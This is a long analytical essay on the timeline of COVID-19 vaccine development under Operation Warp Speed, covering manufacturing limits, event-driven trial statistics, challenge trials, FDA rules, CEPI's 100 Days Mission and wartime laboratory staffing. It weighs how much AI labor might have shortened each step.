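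A company would see the decision differently. At Pfizer's price, 100 million doses bring in $1.95 billion. Getting that money a month sooner is worth about $16 million at 10 percent interest, but only if the vaccine works. Beating a rival to market might be worth more, but few companies would risk $1.5 billion to do so unless somebody else shared the loss.

### Late vaccines and missing doses

Four of the six vaccines missed the end-of-2020 target. None of the six had failed completely by mid-2022, when de Notaristefani wrote that five had approval in the United States or Europe and that Sanofi had recently announced good results. But AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose first orders totaled $4.6 billion, still had no US authorization at the end of 2021. One plant failed to deliver, which delayed two of the programs. This was presumably the Emergent BioSolutions plant, which made vaccine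 for both Janssen and AstraZeneca and had contamination problems.

The two mRNA vaccines arrived on time, but most of the expected doses did not. Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, said in May 2020 that it would deliver "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year. BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) notes that he was too optimistic by a factor of about ten. At the end of December, companies had shipped or were ready to ship about 30 million doses.

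By March 29, 2021, companies had released 226 million doses. They had been releasing about 2.8 million a day since the end of January, a pace that would bring the total to 300 million in late April. The program got its first vaccines authorized on schedule but was about four months late in reaching its target number of doses.

De Notaristefani says that manufacturing was "squarely on the critical path" by the fall of 2020. The FDA needed data from full-scale test batches as well as from the trials, so a late plant could also have delayed authorization. The plants had little time to build up stocks and ran short of materials, but he found that choosing, hiring and training staff was hardest to speed up. The Defense Department lent 16 people for quality control at two sites.

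Looking back, he can't think of anything that would have made much difference to supply except having factories ready beforehand. This supports the skeptics, because a shortage of equipment and trained people limited supply. Optimists could reply that AI systems might have trained new workers much faster, as Davidson and Hadshar expect them to. That would have helped, but the workers would still have needed machines and materials.

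One shortcut may also have reduced the supply of doses. A company told GAO that it hadn't taken the time to find the smallest dose that worked, so it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary. If half the dose had worked as well, the same output would have protected twice as many people.

Delivery also caused delay. Slaoui said in January 2021 that people were getting vaccinated at only a third to a half of the planned rate. The program had shipped the doses that states ordered and assumed the states were ready to use them. Some state and local officials often didn't know how many doses would arrive or when.

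### What Pfizer might have done anyway

Pfizer is the closest we have to a test of what Warp Speed added. It took no US development money, paid for its own trials and factories, and got its vaccine authorized a week before Moderna's. Its partner BioNTech began the human trials in April, before Warp Speed existed, and Pfizer didn't sign its US purchase contract until July. Pfizer's chief executive didn't consider the company part of the program.

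Pfizer's vaccine is an imperfect test of development without government support, because BioNTech had a grant from the German government and the American contract guaranteed Pfizer a buyer if the vaccine worked. Slaoui told BioCentury that 90 percent of what Warp Speed did for Pfizer was to give it a financial reason to take the risk. The program also helped with supplies and distribution. Still, a large company could expect plenty of customers for a working COVID-19 vaccine, and Pfizer was already preparing for its final trial when it signed the contract. Without Warp Speed, the first authorization would probably have come within a few weeks of when it did.

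Moderna depended on the government much more. It was a small company that had never brought a product to market, and it might have struggled to raise the money for a trial of 30,000 people. Some of the crucial help came from the NIH and HHS before Warp Speed began in May 2020. The program then paid for manufacturing, ordered raw materials and brought in machinery from abroad. It also drew on clinics in NIH networks, which made up 20 to 40 percent of the trial sites for the five companies it funded.

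The supply figures give a rough upper limit on how much this mattered. In April 2021, the government expected 487 million doses by the end of May: 200 million each from Pfizer and Moderna, and 87 million of Janssen's single-dose vaccine. That was enough to vaccinate 287 million people. If Moderna and Janssen had both dropped out without the program, Pfizer's doses would have been enough for 100 million. The real difference was probably smaller, since other investors or governments might have supported the two companies.

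Most published estimates of the program's benefits don't include this comparison. For example, the Institute for Progress's *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) credits the program with saving 140,000 American lives by May 2021. That figure seems to count everyone the vaccines saved, including people who would have received Pfizer's vaccine anyway.

Researchers tested COVID-19 treatments in the same emergency as the vaccines, but with much less central control. Slaoui counted more than 400 clinical trials, most of them without a control group, so nobody could tell whether the treatments worked. He was defending his own program, but his explanation is plausible. Doctors and patients were scarce, and small trials occupied them without producing an answer. More researchers with more ideas would have made this worse unless somebody had decided which trials should go first.

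### What happened to the factories and the program

According to Hall and Packard, by the end of 2021 the manufacturing network that Warp Speed helped build was on course to make more than a billion doses a year. The government closed the program that December and gave its remaining work to a new office in HHS. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticizes the program for being temporary, reactive and limited to COVID-19, which left the country less prepared for other diseases.

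Slaoui had argued for a permanent organization that would keep making vaccines against possible future threats. He thought an idle factory would be useless because it would lack trained staff and regulatory approval for its processes. The two unfinished biodefense plants that Warp Speed inherited had already shown the problem.

In August 2025, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The published research will still be available in the next pandemic, but if the teams and production lines are gone, a new program will have to start by hiring and training people, which de Notaristefani found the hardest work to speed up.

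## How long a vaccine trial must wait for infections

Moderna spent much of the 144 days between the start of its final trial and authorization waiting for some of its 30,000 volunteers to catch COVID-19. Half the volunteers had received the vaccine and half a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it. The company could compare the groups only after enough people had fallen ill in their everyday lives.

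In an event-driven trial, researchers analyze the results once a set number of participants have fallen ill, whatever the date. If they fixed the date instead, a few months with little infection could leave them with too few illnesses to tell whether the vaccine works.

### Calculating efficacy

The attack rate is the share of a group that falls ill during the trial. Vaccine efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two groups' attack rates:

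efficacy = 1 − (attack rate with the vaccine ÷ attack rate with the placebo)

The FDA (2020) gave the final figures for the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine in a briefing document for its outside advisers. Of the 17,411 people who received the vaccine, 8 (0.046 percent) fell ill, compared with 162 (0.925 percent) of the 17,511 who received the placebo. The rate in the vaccine group was about a twentieth of the rate in the placebo group, so the efficacy is 95 percent. Because the groups were almost the same size, 1 − 8 ÷ 162 gives the same answer.

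This means that about 95 percent fewer vaccinated people fell ill than would have without the vaccine. Only about one in 2,200 of them caught COVID-19 during the weeks of the count, not 5 percent.

Many of the volunteers' illnesses did not count toward the trials' results. Pfizer and BioNTech counted a case only if the person had symptoms and a positive test at least 7 days after the second dose, and no sign of an earlier infection. Moderna waited 14 days after the second dose. Pfizer's doses were 21 days apart and Moderna's were 28, so an illness could count only from 28 days after the first injection in Pfizer's trial and 42 days in Moderna's. Recruiting more volunteers would not have shortened those periods.

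### Why the companies wanted about 150 cases

The FDA required an estimated efficacy of at least 50 percent, and enough data to be confident that the true figure was above 30 percent. The number of cases a trial needs to meet that standard depends on how easily chance could produce the same result.

If a vaccine does nothing and the groups are equal in size, each new case is equally likely to come from either group. At 30 percent efficacy, there are 0.7 cases in the vaccine group for each case in the placebo group, so the vaccine group has 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41 percent, of all cases. At 60 percent efficacy, its share is 29 percent. With 20 cases in total, the vaccine group would have about eight at the lower efficacy and six at the higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 150 cases, it would have about 62 or 43, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

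*A Comparison of Vaccine Efficacy Elements in Advanced Stage Clinical Trial Protocols* (Oloo, 2020) compared the plans for five large COVID-19 vaccine trials. Each called for between 150 and 164 cases, enough to give a vaccine with 60 percent efficacy about a 90 percent chance of passing.

The companies also planned interim analyses, which are earlier looks at the results. Each extra look gives a poor vaccine another chance to pass by luck, so statisticians make the early tests stricter. Pfizer originally planned its first look at 32 cases. The Pulitzer Center reports that the vaccine would have needed an efficacy of 76.9 percent to pass then, compared with 58.8 percent at 120 cases. This means that no more than 6 of the first 32 cases could be in the vaccine group, or 35 of the first 120.

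Moderna's plan held the overall risk of passing a vaccine with only 30 percent efficacy to 2.5 percent. According to the FDA (2020) briefing document on that vaccine, the limit was 0.02 percent at 53 cases, 0.73 percent at 106 and 2.27 percent at 151. (These add up to more than 2.5 because a lucky result at one look makes a lucky result at the next more likely.)

| | Pfizer/BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
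| Planned interim looks | 62, 92 and 120 cases, after the companies dropped the one at 32 | 53 and 106 cases |
| Planned final count | 164 cases | 151 cases |
| Actual first look | 94 cases, by November 4 | 95 cases, by November 7 |
| Actual final count | 170 cases, by November 14 | 196 cases, by November 21 |
| Final cases, vaccine and placebo | 8 and 162 | 11 and 185 |
| Efficacy, with 95 percent interval | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |

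The results were far from the limits. At 30 percent efficacy, about 39 of the first 95 cases in Moderna's trial would have been in the vaccine group, but only five were.

During a trial, an independent committee can see which group each case belongs to, but the company can't. The committee applies stopping rules the company set in advance. Pfizer's trial would stop for lack of benefit if its predicted chance of success fell below 5 percent. Both trials would also halt if too many severe cases occurred among vaccinated people. Good results would not end either trial, because both companies planned to follow their volunteers for about two years.

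### How fast cases accumulate

A simple formula gives the number of cases per month in a trial with two equal groups:

cases per month = people per group × monthly infection rate without the vaccine × (2 − efficacy)

Suppose a trial has 30,000 participants split evenly between vaccine and placebo, 0.6 percent of the placebo group falls ill each month, and the vaccine has 90 percent efficacy. Each month, the placebo group then has 90 cases and the vaccine group 9, for a total of 99. The 0.6 percent rate is realistic because it matches the average in Pfizer's placebo group.

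| Participants | Placebo group falling ill each month | Cases per month | Months to 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 99 | 1.5 |
| 60,000 | 0.6% | 198 | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.06% | 9.9 | 15 |
| 300,000 | 0.06% | 99 | 1.5 |

If the infection rate is a tenth as high, the same trial takes ten times as long. A government could offset this by paying for ten times as many participants, so the wait isn't fixed the way cell growth is. Money can shorten it, but only to the 28 or 42 days that must pass before a volunteer's illness counts. But 300,000 volunteers need clinics, nurses and test kits, which were scarce in 2020.

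Choosing participants who are more likely to be exposed has the same effect as recruiting more participants. In Moderna's trial, 82 percent of participants were at risk of infection through their work, and a quarter were health workers. Pfizer's trial had 152 sites in six countries, 130 of them in the United States, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

AI labor might help by forecasting outbreaks so that trials could choose sites with high infection rates, since doubling the rate would halve the wait. The forecasts would have to extend about two months ahead, because a site needs time to enroll people and give them both doses. Even short forecasts were difficult in 2020. Around the time of the first results, Pfizer's head of vaccine clinical research told Scientific American that the trial would reach 164 cases by the end of November, but it had 170 by November 14.

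Better analysis saves much less. Pfizer applied for authorization 116 days after the trial began and six days after the cutoff for its final count. If AI systems had checked the data and written the application instantly, Pfizer would have saved those six days. Better planning might save a little more. Janssen's statisticians tested their design with extensive simulations, according to the slides *Statistical Considerations Underlying a COVID-19 Vaccine Phase 3 design* (2021). Their plan allowed weekly checks once the trial had met certain conditions, so a clear result didn't have to wait for the next scheduled analysis.

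A more effective vaccine could save more time than either. In the example above, 32 cases take about ten days. If the vaccine were 95 percent effective, only one or two of those cases would be in the vaccinated group, well under Pfizer's original limit of six. This supports Amodei's argument that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. But fewer cases make the estimate of efficacy less precise. A later trial of the Pfizer vaccine in children had 19 cases, and *Effectiveness of the BNT162b2 vaccine in preventing morbidity and mortality* puts the vaccine's efficacy in that trial at 91 percent, with an interval from 68 to 97. Small counts are even less useful for measuring protection against severe illness. The FDA thought even Pfizer's 170 cases included too few severe ones for a firm conclusion.

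### The surge of autumn 2020

Pfizer had assumed that 1.3 percent of the placebo group would fall ill with Covid-19 in a year. The actual rate was equivalent to 7.3 percent a year. At the assumed rate, a trial of 44,000 people would have needed about six and a half months to reach 164 cases with a vaccine as effective as this one. Pfizer's actual trial passed that number less than three months after cases began to count.

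The difference was due to a very bad epidemic. A White House task force called the rise that autumn the "most rapid increase in cases," according to The Day's *FDA review confirms safety, efficacy of Pfizer coronavirus vaccine* (2020). By the end of November, COVID-19 had killed more than 260,000 people in the United States. Moderna announced that cases in its trial had risen so quickly within a week that its first interim analysis would include far more than the planned 53. The company counted 95 cases in the two months to November 7 and another 101 in the next two weeks. Some of the jump came from volunteers whose infections had just become eligible to be counted, but by early November about three-quarters of the volunteers were at least a month past their second dose.

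Pfizer had also tried to speed up the trial by adding people. In September, it proposed increasing enrollment from about 30,000 to 44,000, as Drug Discovery and Development reported. The increase probably helped less than one might expect from its size, because nearly 6,000 participants joined after October 9, too late for any illness they developed to count in the first analysis.

Pfizer could have had a result sooner if it and the FDA had agreed more quickly on how many cases the first analysis needed. Some experts thought 32 were too few, and the companies dropped their planned analysis at that number after discussions with the FDA (Pfizer and BioNTech, 2020). Fortune (2020) reports that Pfizer stopped testing volunteers' samples for the virus during the talks. By the time it started again, there were 94 cases. An earlier result probably wouldn't have led to earlier authorization, because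 the FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. Pfizer didn't have that until mid-November, about when it reached its final case count. Even if the infections had occurred immediately, authorization would therefore have come little sooner unless the FDA had also relaxed the safety requirement.

### When the cases run out

Other vaccine trials had too few infections to measure efficacy. In Liberia in 2015, researchers planned to test Ebola vaccines on about 28,000 people, but the epidemic was ending as they began, so they stopped enrolling at 1,500 and couldn't measure efficacy. A US-led trial of a Zika vaccine enrolled more than 2,000 people from 2017 on, but Zika had already become rare in the Americas, and too few participants caught it to show whether the vaccine worked.

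Both trials had money and a candidate vaccine but too few infections, and further analysis of the results could not have made up for that. Starting earlier might have, so AI labor could help by getting a vaccine to the trial stage while an epidemic is still growing. This is another reason it mattered that Moderna went from the virus's sequence to the first human dose in 66 days.

Few Ebola cases remained in Guinea in 2015, so researchers tested a vaccine among the contacts of each new patient, and the contacts of those contacts, rather than among people across the country. They vaccinated some of these groups right away and others three weeks later. From the tenth day on, there were 16 cases in the groups that had to wait and none in those vaccinated right away. A conventional trial of the same size would probably have had almost no cases.

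This is the best evidence from the history of these trials that clever thinking can shorten the wait. The researchers couldn't create more infections, but they worked out where the next ones were likely to occur. Smallpox workers had used a similar approach decades earlier. It depended on field teams who could trace contacts and keep the vaccine extremely cold. The approach suits Ebola better than COVID-19, which people often spread before they know they have it.

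### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the disease. If half of the unprotected volunteers become infected, a trial with 50 people in each group would have about 25 infections in the placebo group and, if the vaccine is 90 percent effective, two or three in the vaccine group. The researchers would know the result within weeks of the exposure, however rare the disease was outside the trial.

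Supporters argued in 2020 that young, healthy adults faced a low risk of dying from COVID-19 and could choose to accept it, as people do when they donate a kidney to a stranger. Bringing an effective vaccine forward by even a month could save thousands of lives. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable cure and knew little about long-term effects, so volunteers couldn't properly understand the risk. A volunteer's death might also have turned people against vaccines.

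I find nothing inconsistent in accepting both arguments, since the answer depends on how much time such a trial would save.

The British government announced funding for its deliberate-infection study in October 2020, and the first volunteers received the virus in March 2021, three months after the first vaccine authorizations. The researchers gave it to 36 people aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. The study was designed to find a suitable dose of virus and didn't test a vaccine.

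An earlier start might not have helped much. If officials had funded the study in April 2020 and it had taken the same five months to prepare, the first volunteers would have received the virus in September. Finding the right dose and then testing a vaccine would have taken at least another two months, so results would have come no earlier than November, when the ordinary trials reported. AI labor could have sped up the study's design and paperwork, but staff would still have had to grow the virus to medical standards and care for volunteers in quarantine.

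Challenge trials also couldn't have fully replaced the large trials. The FDA wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, and results from healthy 25-year-olds might not have applied to the elderly, who most needed protection. Challenge trials would have been more valuable if the epidemic had faded that summer and left the large trials without cases.

### Antibody levels as a substitute

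The other way to avoid the wait is to measure something that changes sooner. Vaccinated people produce antibodies within weeks, and a blood test can measure them. If regulators knew what antibody level protected people, they could judge a vaccine without counting infections.

In 2020 nobody knew what antibody level protected people against COVID-19. To find it, researchers had to compare the antibodies of vaccinated people who fell ill with those of vaccinated people who stayed well. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* describes how researchers made this comparison using blood that Moderna's volunteers gave 57 days after their first dose. They used cases from the placebo-controlled part of the trial, which ran until March 2021. Antibody levels couldn't have replaced the slow trial, because researchers needed its data to learn which level was protective.

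This is a problem for Amodei's suggestion of approval in about two months. At that point Moderna had only its first trial, with 120 participants in all. Regulators would have had to rely on early antibody results without knowing how much protection they indicated.

With hindsight, they would have been right about Moderna. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reports that efficacy was still 93.2 percent after a median of 5.3 months. But CureVac's mRNA vaccine also had early results good enough for the company to begin a large trial. *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* reports that its efficacy in that trial was 48.2 percent, just below the FDA's minimum. New variants of the virus may explain part of the difference in efficacy. Still, if regulators had approved vaccines based on the first antibody results, millions of people could have received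 the weaker one.

The wait became shorter for later products once researchers had linked antibodies to protection. Regulators accepted antibody comparisons for updated boosters instead of asking for another large count of infections. AI labor could have helped find that link faster, but only after enough vaccinated people had fallen ill, and Moderna's final count in November 2020 included just 11 such cases.

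## What regulators overlapped and what they kept

Pfizer asked the FDA to authorize its COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, and the agency decided three weeks later. Most of the time before the request went to making and testing the vaccine.

| Stage of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| From the genetic sequence to the first human dose (April 23) | 104 |
| To the start of the large trial (July 27) | 95 |
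| To the cutoff for the final case count (November 14) | 110 |
| To the application (November 20) | 6 |
| To US authorization (December 11) | 21 |
| Total | 336 |

If the FDA had authorized the vaccine the day it received the application, the vaccine would have arrived only 6 percent sooner. But by then regulators and companies had removed most of the usual waiting. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, compared the fastest COVID-19 vaccines with earlier ones in *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), which gives these times.

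| | Usual time | Fastest COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Final trial | 26 to 48 months | About 4 months |
| Gaps between steps, such as handovers and internal reviews | About 12 months | Under 3 weeks |
| Filing, review and approval | 12 months | Under a month |

The time in the last two rows was mostly spent waiting for decisions, and it shrank by nearly two years in total. That is about the low end of the range for time saved on the final trial. The figure for gaps is an estimate based partly on interviews, so it may be quite inaccurate.

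### Emergency authorization, rolling review and merged trials

To get a full license, a company must show that its vaccine is safe and effective. Emergency use authorization has a lower legal standard. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against a serious disease, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

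For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA chose to ask for much more evidence than the law required for emergency authorization. In its nonbinding guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the agency said it wanted clear and compelling results from at least one large final trial, because millions of healthy people might receive the vaccines. As a result, when the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, the evidence of efficacy was close to what a license would require, and the main thing missing was longer follow-up.

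In a rolling review, regulators read data as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete application. British regulators reviewed Pfizer's data this way before authorizing the vaccine on December 2. The FDA did much the same and asked companies to send manufacturing details at least a month before they applied.

Pfizer also saved time by using AI to check its trial data. Companies normally need three to six weeks after the last cases are entered to find and correct errors. According to CEPI, Pfizer's AI tools checked the data as they came in, and the company finished within 22 hours. At the usual pace, authorization would have come around the new year or later. Pfizer would presumably have hurried even without AI, so AI probably accounts for only part of the time saved.

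Merging trial stages saved Pfizer and BioNTech several weeks. They tested several candidates and doses side by side, then combined the second and final stages in a trial that began on July 27, about 13 weeks after their first human dose. Moderna, which ran separate first and second trials, started its large trial the same day, 19 weeks after its first dose. Pfizer's size and existing network of trial sites also helped. But merging stages gives a company fewer natural points at which to stop and reconsider.

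The FDA also allowed some safety work to overlap. Companies could run some animal studies alongside the first human trials, and they could submit draft toxicity reports if the final ones followed within 120 days.

But the agency wanted certain animal results before companies enrolled large numbers of people. Companies could start small trials without those results, while few people were at risk. The agency was worried about enhanced respiratory disease, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse. This had happened to infants given a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, and some animals given experimental SARS or MERS vaccines had developed similar lung damage.

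### One trial and three decisions

Britain, the United States and the European Union all relied mainly on the same large trial of Pfizer's vaccine. Britain authorized the vaccine 12 days after Pfizer's US application, the United States after 21 days and the EU after 31, on December 21.

The EU granted a conditional marketing authorization, a license that obliges the company to supply further data. Britain and the United States gave temporary emergency permission. The FDA held a public meeting of outside advisers on December 10, and its policy was to publish the evidence at least two full business days beforehand.

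If the FDA had worked as fast as the British regulator, it would have finished nine days sooner. More reviewers or AI labor might have saved some of those days, but a public meeting takes time because outsiders need to read the evidence before they can question it.

### The two rules the FDA kept

In June 2020, the FDA set a minimum efficacy of 50 percent for COVID-19 vaccines. Heidt reports in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that experts disagreed over whether this was too low or too high. A weak vaccine could also make a better one harder to test, because volunteers are less willing to risk getting a placebo once a vaccine is available.

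Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines easily met this requirement. The FDA later dropped the fixed minimum and asked companies to justify their figures instead, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*.

The second rule, which required a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, was disputed. At least half the vaccinated volunteers had to pass that point, which didn't happen in Pfizer's trial until mid-November, after the presidential election on November 3.

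RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked the FDA's guidance on emergency use authorization for COVID-19 vaccines. On October 6, the FDA disclosed part of the guidance in papers for a committee meeting and published the full version hours later. Two unnamed officials denied that the guidance had been blocked and said it had gone through the review process, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) attributes several weeks of delay to the administration's opposition.

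Two FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), made the scientific case for the rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that doctors can plausibly link to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves a little time to notice and investigate them. The first antibodies peak within two to four weeks of vaccination, so good early results might fade in the second month. Two months was already a compromise, since the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a license, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency list.

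The best argument against the rule is that people were dying while the FDA waited, and the virus was far more dangerous to some people than to others. For a nursing-home resident in November 2020, two months of possible exposure might well have been riskier than a vaccine with one month of follow-up. The FDA designed its rule for a vaccine that millions of healthy people would take. It could have used less evidence to authorize the vaccine first for those at highest risk.

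I think authorizing the vaccine on earlier evidence would have been a reasonable choice, but it would probably have saved little time. Pfizer's trial had 94 cases by November 4. If the company had applied on that evidence and each later step had taken as long as it really did, authorization would have come on December 1, ten days earlier than it did. An earlier look at fewer cases might have saved a few more weeks.

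Manufacturing could then have caused a delay. The FDA generally wanted at least three full-scale test batches from each plant, and de Notaristefani says plants were still making them that fall. Relaxing one requirement would have saved time only until the next one caused a delay.

### Testing the two-month claim

Amodei suggests that regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months, which would have required a much larger change. Counting from Moderna's first human dose, approval would have come around May 16, 2020. The table shows what the FDA would have had to do without.

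| Missing evidence | What regulators would not have known |
|---|---|
| The second trial, which began on May 29 | How a larger group of people would react |
| The final trial, which began on July 27 | Whether the vaccine prevented COVID-19 |
| Two months' follow-up in the final trial | Whether protection faded quickly or side effects appeared late |
| At least five severe cases in the placebo group | Whether the vaccine made the disease worse |

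Regulators would have had early antibody results and a few weeks of safety data from the 120 people in Moderna's first trial. That is little evidence about safety. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* people take a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

With 120 people, the limit is 1 in 40. Among 100 million vaccinated people, that could mean 2.5 million cases of a side effect nobody had seen in the trial. With 3,000 people, roughly the minimum the FDA wanted, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which could mean 100,000 cases. These are worst cases, and experience with other vaccines made such high rates unlikely. But mRNA vaccines were new enough that regulators couldn't rely heavily on that experience.

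Russia authorized the Gamaleya Institute's vaccine on August 11, 2020, 55 days after the first human dose on June 17 and before the final trial began on September 7. China authorized Sinopharm's vaccine 101 days after its first human dose. Regulators in both countries relied on safety and antibody data and had no results on whether the vaccines prevented illness. The WHO added Sinopharm's vaccine to its emergency list about ten months after China authorized it, and Gamaleya's was still waiting to be listed in October 2022.

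A government can approve a vaccine in two months if it is willing to do so before knowing whether the vaccine works. But a vaccine approved in May would have been in very short supply. Moderna had only announced in April that it would hire more staff and move from two shifts on weekdays to three every day.

A more modest way to save time is to keep the large trial and use all the best practices of 2020. CEPI estimates that a company doing this could get a vaccine authorized in about 250 to 300 days. Pfizer's first authorization, in Britain, took 326 days, so this would save about four to eleven weeks.

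### CEPI's plan for 100 days

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have a vaccine ready for first use, and for large-scale manufacturing, within 100 days of recognizing a dangerous new pathogen. For COVID-19, that would have meant having a vaccine in April 2020. The world had recorded just over 2 million cases by then, compared with almost 70 million by December, according to CEPI's *What will it take?* CEPI divides the 100 days roughly as follows.

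| Stage | Days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 30 | Adapt an existing vaccine to the new virus and make the first doses |
| Evidence | 60 | Test the immune response and safety in a quickly growing group of people |
| Filing | 10 | Finish a review that regulators began during the trial |

This timetable has very little slack. Moderna needed 42 days to make its first doses in 2020, and CEPI thinks five weeks is achievable for an mRNA vaccine. If the vaccine needs two doses 28 days apart, as Moderna's did, nearly half of the 60 days for evidence passes between the doses. CEPI would prefer a single-dose vaccine, or an early blood test that predicts the response to the second dose.

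The plan also can't meet either of the FDA's 2020 rules. It leaves no time to show 50 percent efficacy, and two months of follow-up would take up the entire testing period even if every volunteer received a single dose on the first day. CEPI proposes offering the vaccine first to people at highest risk, once tests show a good immune response, and continuing to collect evidence before extending it to everyone else. This is a more careful version of what Russia and China did. It would be much safer if researchers had already tested a similar vaccine against a related virus.

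Most of the savings in time therefore have to come from work done before the outbreak. CEPI wants prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, clinics ready to run trials, factories with trained staff, better disease surveillance, and early biological signs that a vaccine will protect people. AI labor could help design the prototypes and search for those signs, but somebody still has to test the prototypes in people and pay for factories that are mostly idle between emergencies. CEPI also warns that a sign of protection against one virus may not predict protection against related viruses.

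By January 2026, the 100 Days Mission's target was "not yet achievable in many areas," according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Research funding had fallen, and the United States had closed programs for new COVID-19 vaccines and antiviral drugs. The Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* reports that most candidate products had stalled in the first stage of human trials. There was some progress, including new vaccine manufacturing and stronger drug regulators in Africa.

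In *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (August 2026), Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues found that civilian and military organizations already had many of the necessary capabilities. They judged the main barriers "often operational rather than technical," and recommended arranging money for risky early manufacturing before the next emergency. They also want countries to agree in advance to shorten their own reviews once a trusted regulator has made an emergency decision.

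### Whether faster review lasted

Some of the FDA's pandemic methods could have carried over to ordinary drugs. In June 2025, the agency announced national priority vouchers, through which it aims to give selected companies a decision within one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. It also gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that can summarize documents and compare product labels.

Even if the vouchers meet their target, they would shorten the regulatory process only slightly. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through that process, so cutting ten months from about 90 months would make it about 1.1 times as fast. The voucher's clock starts only after the company has finished the trials and submitted its complete application.

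The FDA has also lost people who knew how to run a fast review. Peter Marks, who headed its vaccine center in 2020, resigned under pressure in March 2025, according to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*.

### Political will and the supply of reviewers

Much of the delay that disappeared in 2020 came from waiting for decisions and had little to do with a shortage of thinking. Companies cut the gaps between steps by removing layers of management and letting smaller teams decide on incomplete data. Moderna held daily meetings with its chief executive. Even if an AI system had instantly prepared the papers for the old committees, the next step would still have had to wait for the committees to meet.

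Politics could slow decisions as well as speed them up. The FDA's experts had settled on the two-month rule by September, but the agency then spent several weeks in a dispute with the White House that more experts would not have resolved.

Review, by contrast, takes a lot of skilled work. Regulators moved quickly in 2020 partly by reassigning staff to a few urgent vaccines. CEPI doubts that many agencies, if any, could give that much attention to numerous companies for long. AI labor could help most here. If it did enough of the checking, regulators might be able to read the data on hundreds of ordinary drugs as it arrived, the way they did for a few vaccines in 2020. Governments would still have to let regulators act on what they read.

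## What was gained by adding scientists and engineers

Regulators sped up their COVID-19 reviews partly by assigning more staff to them. American wartime laboratories added far more people. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed microwave radar, had about 30 physicists in December 1940 and nearly 3,900 employees by August 1945. Recruits like these are probably the best historical stand-in for AI labor, although they could also do physical work, and the laboratories gave them money and equipment.

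### How three laboratories grew

| Group | Early count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | about 30 physicists in December 1940 | 3,897 employees in August 1945 |
| Fuze laboratory | 100 staff in 1942 | 700 staff in 1944 |
| Los Alamos, total population | about 1,500 in January 1943 | 5,675 at the end of 1944, and about 8,200 in 1945 |
| Los Alamos, Army technical detachment | formed in October 1943 | 1,823 men in October 1945 |

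The counts for the fuze laboratory come from *APL and the VT Fuze*, and those for Los Alamos from Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). The Los Alamos population includes builders, soldiers and families, so it greatly overstates the number of scientists. Officials kept the total secret, and nobody attempted a census until April 1946. MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the Radiation Laboratory's peak size at 3,500, while the American Institute of Physics gives almost 3,900.

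At its peak, the Radiation Laboratory had 1,189 scientists and engineers and about 2,700 other workers, including technicians, mechanics and secretaries. For every researcher, more than two people helped build equipment, run tests and keep the laboratory operating. AI labor could do some of that work, such as drafting and paperwork, but not the machining.

### What the recruits did

The Radiation Laboratory's first recruits were mostly physicists, many of whom had built particle accelerators. They divided the radar into parts, such as the transmitter tube, the antenna and the receiver, and gave each part to a small group. On January 4, 1941, less than two months after the laboratory's first meeting, their test set picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. It used separate antennas for sending and receiving, which was impractical in a plane. Six days later, a team under Jim Lawson, a former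 radio amateur, got it working with a single antenna. In March, a test plane carrying the radar detected surfaced submarines three miles away.

A few dozen people had done most of this. Later recruits mainly widened the range of work. By the end of the war, the laboratory had developed more than 100 radar systems. Its staff taught manufacturers how to build them and installed them at air bases. About 100 people worked at a branch in England.

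But adding people didn't necessarily bring any one radar into use sooner. The SCR-584 antiaircraft radar took more than two and a half years to get from its rooftop test to battle, even though the laboratory grew rapidly in that time. More physicists at MIT could do little to speed up the Army's redesign or factory production.

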